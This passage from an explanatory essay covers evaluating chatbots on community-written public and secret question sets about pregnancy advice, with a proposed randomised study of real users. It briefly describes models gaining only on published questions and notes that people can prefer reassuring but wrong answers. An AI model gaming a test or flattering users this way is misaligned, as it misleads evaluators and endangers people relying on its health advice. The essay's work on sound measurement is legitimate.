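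The simulation can't show whether secrecy helps or harms real tests. Dave and colleagues invented the weights, and they used the difference between public and private weights to represent several things at once, including memorised questions. In runs where simple rules replaced the language models, the gap in clinical and legal reasoning stopped widening once the researchers added a test of expert knowledge to the opening set. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it doesn't predict any real market.

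As a precaution, a community can write all its public and private questions together and split them at random, at no extra cost. The two sets will then differ only by chance. If different writers produce the private questions a year after the public ones, the two sets may end up being different tests.

### Examples for the developer, secrecy for the check

A community can't use the same questions both to help developers fix a model and to test whether the fix works more widely. An engineer who wants to fix bad advice about bleeding in pregnancy needs to see real questions, the model's answers and an explanation of what is wrong with them. But once the engineer has seen them, a better score on those questions no longer shows whether the model also answers other people's questions better. If the community keeps everything secret, it can still test a fix, but developers won't have enough information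 to make one.

A random split lets developers see some questions while the organisation keeps the rest secret, as in the randomised-disclosure experiment, where developers get half the questions on each chosen topic. But testing on fewer questions makes the score less precise. An organisation with 100 questions that keeps 50 of them secret will have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points on the secret half. Small groups could get more precise scores by pooling their questions on a shared subject.

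Each set of secret questions is also safe for only one round, because the company behind a closed model sees the questions during testing. At Samiksha's rate, 400 new questions would cost Rs. 4,000, or less than $50, plus the cost of coordination and checking. A community could write 2,000 questions at once, publish a random 400 and divide the rest into four secret sets for the next four releases. The sets would be about equally difficult, but some answers would go out of date before the questions were used.

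### Two halves and a thousand users

Even a score on secret questions is only an indirect measure of what happens to people who use the model. Unlike Samiksha's question writers, a frightened user may leave out the most important symptom. To find out whether a better score means better results for users, researchers would also have to observe users.

Suppose health organisations in one district write 800 questions about pregnancy with checkable answers. A researcher splits them at random, publishes 400 with the correct answers and the current chatbot's mistakes, and keeps the other 400 private. When the chatbot's developer releases its next model, the researcher tests the old and new models on both halves on the same day.

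The researcher also recruits 1,000 people who have a real question about a pregnancy, and assigns each at random to the old or the new chatbot. Each person talks to the chatbot for as long as they like, in their own words, and then says what they plan to do. A midwife who doesn't know which chatbot they used decides whether the plan is sound, and corrects any dangerous plan before the person leaves. Two weeks later, someone calls each person to ask what they actually did.

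| Public half | Secret half | Users' plans | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No change | No change | The model learned the published questions |
| Better | Better | No change | The model learned the subject, but the test leaves out something users need |
| Better | Better | Better | The gain on the test reached users |
| No change | No change | Better | The model improved in a way the test doesn't measure |

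Mixed results are likely. If scores rise from 60% to 80% on the public half of the questions and from 60% to 68% on the secret half, about 12 of the 20 points gained on the public half are specific to those questions, with a margin of error of about six points. If each chatbot has 500 users and about 70% of them make sound plans, the margin of error on the difference between the chatbots would also be about six points. Halving that margin would take 4,000 people in total, so the study could miss a small benefit that would matter across a whole country.

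The researcher should also ask people whether they liked the answers. Comparing their ratings with the midwives' verdicts would show how reliably votes like Arena's indicate good outcomes. Collecting only the ratings would be much cheaper, but people can like a reassuring answer that is wrong. If people preferred one chatbot but made worse plans with it, a developer that trained on their votes would make its model worse for them.

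Comparing one pair of models can show only whether one gain in score helped users. To learn whether the test's scores are a reliable guide, the organisations would have to repeat the study over several releases and in other districts, and check whether the models that gained most on the secret questions also helped people most. If that held for pregnancy advice, they could rely on the secret questions for routine checks and bring in users only occasionally. They would need separate evidence for subjects such as farming or tenancy law, where a good answer may depend more on what the user can afford to do.
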